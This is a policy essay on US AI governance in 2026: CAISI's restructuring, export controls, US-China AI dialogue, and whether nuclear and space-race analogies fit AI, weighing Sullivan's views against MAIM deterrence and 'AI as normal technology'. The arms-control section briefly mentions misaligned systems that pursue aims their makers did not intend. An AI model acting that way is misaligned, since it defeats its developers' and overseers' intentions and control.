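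The Commerce Department soon showed that it could restrict a model without any power over testing. Fudan University reports that on 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic that its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, were subject to export controls everywhere outside the United States and for foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic turned off access worldwide and sent technical staff to discuss restoring it. This restriction was closer to the way governments have treated nuclear technology than anything in section 3.3, and it relied on trade law, with no published standard that a developer could try to meet.

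Testing also became less open. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had announced the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released them by 10 September.

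### The center at the end of 2026

CAISI had meanwhile lost two directors. The first left within days of his appointment in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He prefers "super intelligence," and by October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

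The center's independence was also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump might bring the center more influence and money. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where the government crash-tests cars itself, publishes the results and sets national standards.

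CAISSI was still doing some of the work that Biden had assigned to AISI. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the center asked on 24 November for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift," the help a model gives beyond what a person could do alone. Biden had asked for guidance on closely related questions in section 3.3.

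Congress could give the center a firmer basis than Biden did. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the center by memorandum.

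## Is AI like nuclear weapons and space flight in the ways that matter?

In his War College speech, Sullivan said AI differs from earlier technologies in how fast it is developing, how uncertain its future is, and how much companies lead its development. The historical evidence is strongest for the point about companies. It is weaker for the other two, because the atomic bomb arrived about as quickly as modern AI did, and the people who planned for nuclear weapons and space flight were often badly wrong about what was coming.

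### How long the breakthroughs took

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb less than seven years later. A reasonable starting point for AI is the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017.

| | Atomic bomb | Moon landing | Modern AI |
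|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Sputnik, October 1957 | Transformer, June 2017 |
| Milestone | First test, July 1945 | Apollo 11, July 1969 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Time between | 6 years 7 months | 11 years 9 months | 5 years 5 months |
| Who paid | US government | US government | Mostly private companies |
| Who owned the result | US government | US government | Private companies |

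Comparisons of how fast the three technologies developed depend heavily on the dates chosen. Researchers named the field of artificial intelligence in 1956, and measured from that year, AI has developed more slowly than nuclear weapons or space flight. Nuclear weapons also kept improving after 1945. In 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device several hundred times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. Space flight is a better example of a technology that slowed down. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, after Congress had cut NASA's budget.

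AI spreads faster than the bomb did. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American test, and only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964. In October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead over China in frontier AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The early space race was about that close. The first American satellite went up four months after Sputnik, and John Glenn orbited the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

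### What the planners expected

Sullivan called the uncertainty about AI unprecedented, which is hard to reconcile with early forecasts about nuclear weapons. In his 1939 letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein warned that an atomic bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. In September 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but Soviet scientists had tested one three weeks earlier. Space planners were instead too optimistic. In 1969 a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew told President Richard Nixon that astronauts could reach Mars in the 1980s.

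A narrower version of Sullivan's claim holds up better. By early 1945, physicists had a theory of what a working bomb would do, though they disagreed about how large the explosion would be. AI developers can often predict how much better a bigger model will be at guessing the next word of a text, but they have much more trouble predicting which new abilities the model will have.

Sullivan described two camps of experts in 2024, and events in 2026 have favored the one that expected rapid progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson recounts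 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture dates from 2002 and concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems.

A mathematical proof is no evidence, though, against the other camp's view that the "last-mile work" would matter most.

### Who paid and who owned

The Manhattan Project cost the government about $2 billion, and DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford, accepted a fee of one dollar. NASA spent about $25 billion on Apollo. Boeing, Grumman and other companies built the rockets and spacecraft for a single customer that set the goal and owned what they delivered. AI companies choose their own goals and customers.

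Sullivan has since put this contrast too strongly. In a 2025 interview, he called AI the first technology this important to national security that the government "really had very little to do with." In his 2024 speech, he had credited the Defense Department and other agencies with much of the AI research of the twentieth century.

AI's private leadership also sets it apart much less from space flight today than from the early space age. AT&T paid for the Telstar communications satellite in 1962 and reimbursed NASA for launching it. NASA now pays SpaceX, which owns the rockets, to fly astronauts to the International Space Station.

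### How Sullivan's view developed

In his January 2025 interview with Axios, Sullivan said the government would need "a new model of relationship" with AI companies because private actors held so much capability. He left open whether that meant regulation, government support or something more ambitious. The reporters wrote that staying ahead in AI made the Manhattan Project seem tiny, but they were not quoting him.

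That summer, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, host Nathan Labenz asked Sullivan whether the United States and China could reach a stable balance, as the nuclear powers had. Sullivan proposed "managed competition," in which they compete hard but talk enough to avoid a war. He described talks on shared AI dangers as "kind of a modern version of arms control," and said Washington had handled such talks well with Moscow. A few minutes later he warned against imposing a framework "borrowed from deterrence theories that related to nuclear weapons."

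Sullivan can consistently copy the Cold War habit of negotiating with a rival without assuming that threats of retaliation will keep the peace as they did then. He thought it too early for a full theory, but he offered a few aims: America should stay ahead at the frontier, prevent any other country from getting far enough ahead to threaten it at will, and keep lines of communication open. He was skeptical of any grand bargain because he considered competition with China "a chronic condition."

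### Five differences from arms control

Sullivan set out his reasons in a late 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, which the University of Melbourne's Asialink center republished as *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He granted that the analogy with nuclear arms control "has some merit," because superpowers are responsible for managing dangerous technologies and had done so by treaty even at the height of the Cold War. He then gave five reasons why AI would need a different approach.

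Sullivan began with verification. Inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles, let alone discover everything an algorithm can do. Cold War negotiators had a milder form of this problem. In 1972 they limited missile launchers instead of warheads, partly because satellites could see launchers. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to count chips and data centers, but that count would probably be rough, judging by Sullivan's own figures. He said at Harvard that China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to foreign computers bring its effective share closer to 40 percent.

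Dual use is also harder to handle with AI than with nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons generally use about 90 percent, so the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure the difference. But the same AI model can help a chemist design a drug or a poison. Sullivan did make the line between civilian and military nuclear technology sound clearer than it was, though. India got the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

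Arms control dealt mainly with states threatening other states. With AI, Sullivan also worried about terrorists and about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. Misalignment has no real nuclear counterpart, because warheads have no aims. The threat from terrorists may make diplomacy easier in one respect, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist gets help with a bioweapon. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way in the 1960s, when they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep other countries from acquiring the weapons they both had.

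Sullivan also pointed out that competing private companies develop American AI, so more people have to take part in any discussion of its risks. Of the differences he listed, this seems the easiest to overcome. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise it. A treaty on AI could contain a similar rule, although Congress would probably have to give American officials the power to enforce it.

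Sullivan's last reason was uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. He wrote that a nuclear detonation might be slightly bigger or smaller, but "you basically knew what you were dealing with." The Castle Bravo test of 1954 is a strong counterexample. American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Still, the scientists knew the test would produce a very large explosion. The uncertainty about AI is more basic, because a developer may not know what kind of ability a new model will have.

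### A different precedent for each future

In January 2026, Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in Foreign Affairs. They asked whether AI would reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals could easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China was racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and they recommended that the government prepare a plan for each.

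The nuclear and space comparisons fit only some of these worlds. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman expected "something between an arms race and a space race." This was the only world in which they thought Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0," with public money, military secrecy and perhaps a single organization in charge. If China is not racing, America would lead alone and would have to build an international order that others trusted, which they compared to its task in 1945. If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is not racing, AI would resemble many earlier technologies, and countries would compete over sales and adoption, as they did with 5G mobile networks.

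This is a better way to use history than asking whether AI is like the bomb, because it ties each precedent to conditions that people can check. It also makes the Manhattan Project look like a less useful precedent. The estimated six-month lead suggests that catching up is fairly easy, though six months could be a large gap if AI is improving fast enough. Sullivan and Feldman wrote that in a world with superintelligence, easy copying and a racing China, a single national champion would add little security because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. They preferred heavy spending on research and stronger defenses against cyberattacks and disease.

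At Harvard that October, Sullivan put more weight on safety than he had at the War College. He said that perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom," in which both countries are so intent on winning that neither takes precautions. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had given much the same warning in 2018. Sullivan did not think China was ready to agree on "pacing the frontier," but he expected the two governments to reach some kind of understanding eventually.

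### What the talks with China achieved

Sullivan admits in his essay that the Geneva meeting of May 2024 produced no significant results, although the two sides identified dangers that needed more work. Biden and Xi's statement that November on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing had to differ visibly from Moscow.

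The statement included no means of verification, and there is little sign that either government wanted to let a machine control its nuclear weapons. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything in this area while competing.

Trump resumed the talks. He and Xi agreed on a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that officials held a first session in September as part of trade negotiations. Later that month the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone,"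 but that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. The White House also said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it AI.

The Cold War hotline also began without much detail. Washington and Moscow set it up as a teletype link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not agree until 1971 on a list of events that each must report at once, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. For the AI channel to be useful in an emergency, the two governments will need a similar list, probably in less than eight years.

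Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

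An agreement between Trump and Xi to involve humans in military AI decisions would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but its scope is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions." An air defense system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator might violate a rule covering any military decision but comply with one covering only major actions. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

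### The case for deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw far more on the nuclear age than Sullivan does. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could give the rival lasting dominance, by hacking the systems that train the model or, at the extreme, by bombing the data center. Since every government can foresee this, none should make the attempt. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

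MAIM is attractive because it does not depend on a treaty or on trust, and because large data centers are hard to hide and defend. "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, which is a practical answer to the danger from terrorists.

When Labenz raised the paper in his interview, Sullivan talked about managed competition instead of discussing the paper's details. His points about verification and uncertainty still count against it. Mutual assured destruction has a country retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on a judgment about what a rival's unfinished model will be able to do. The country may be too late if it waits for proof, but acting on a mistaken judgment could start a war over a harmless project.

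Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer nuclear precedent for sabotaging AI projects. Some historians think the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons program. Sabotage could similarly encourage governments to spread their AI computers among hidden sites.

Sullivan does not fully avoid the problem that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are trying to solve. He told Labenz that no other country should gain an advantage that America could not answer, but he did not explain what Washington should do if diplomacy failed to prevent it. He and Feldman also wrote that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it. A government that seriously considers stopping them is already close to the world that MAIM describes.

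### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the nuclear comparison is misleading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the Internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish inventing a method from making useful products, and both from the slow work of changing how people and organizations operate. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and routines, which took about forty years. On this view, a sudden jump in what models can do will not change the world equally suddenly.

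Much of Sullivan's experience supports them. He agreed with Labenz in 2025 that the White House was behind in adopting chatbots, and admitted that he had used them far less as National Security Adviser than afterward.

Sullivan disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how much to stake on one forecast. His Project Syndicate essay places their "normal" view at one end of a wide range, with an explosion of superintelligence within a few years at the other. Someone responsible for national security cannot plan only for slow progress, because mistakes would be much harder to repair if progress were fast. The 2026 results make that caution look wiser, though Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they were writing about AI's effects, not its test scores.

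Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker where one person can do harm without waiting for an institution to change. A hospital needs years to approve and learn a new system, but a criminal who gets a new model can immediately use it to try to break into the hospital's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing for this with better defenses and wide access to AI for defenders. They also left military AI out of their analysis, which makes it less useful to the officers Sullivan was addressing.

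The remaining dispute is over the most advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that confining it to a few companies or countries would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a handful of systems. Sullivan would accept some of that risk to protect the American lead, in case forecasts of faster progress are right.
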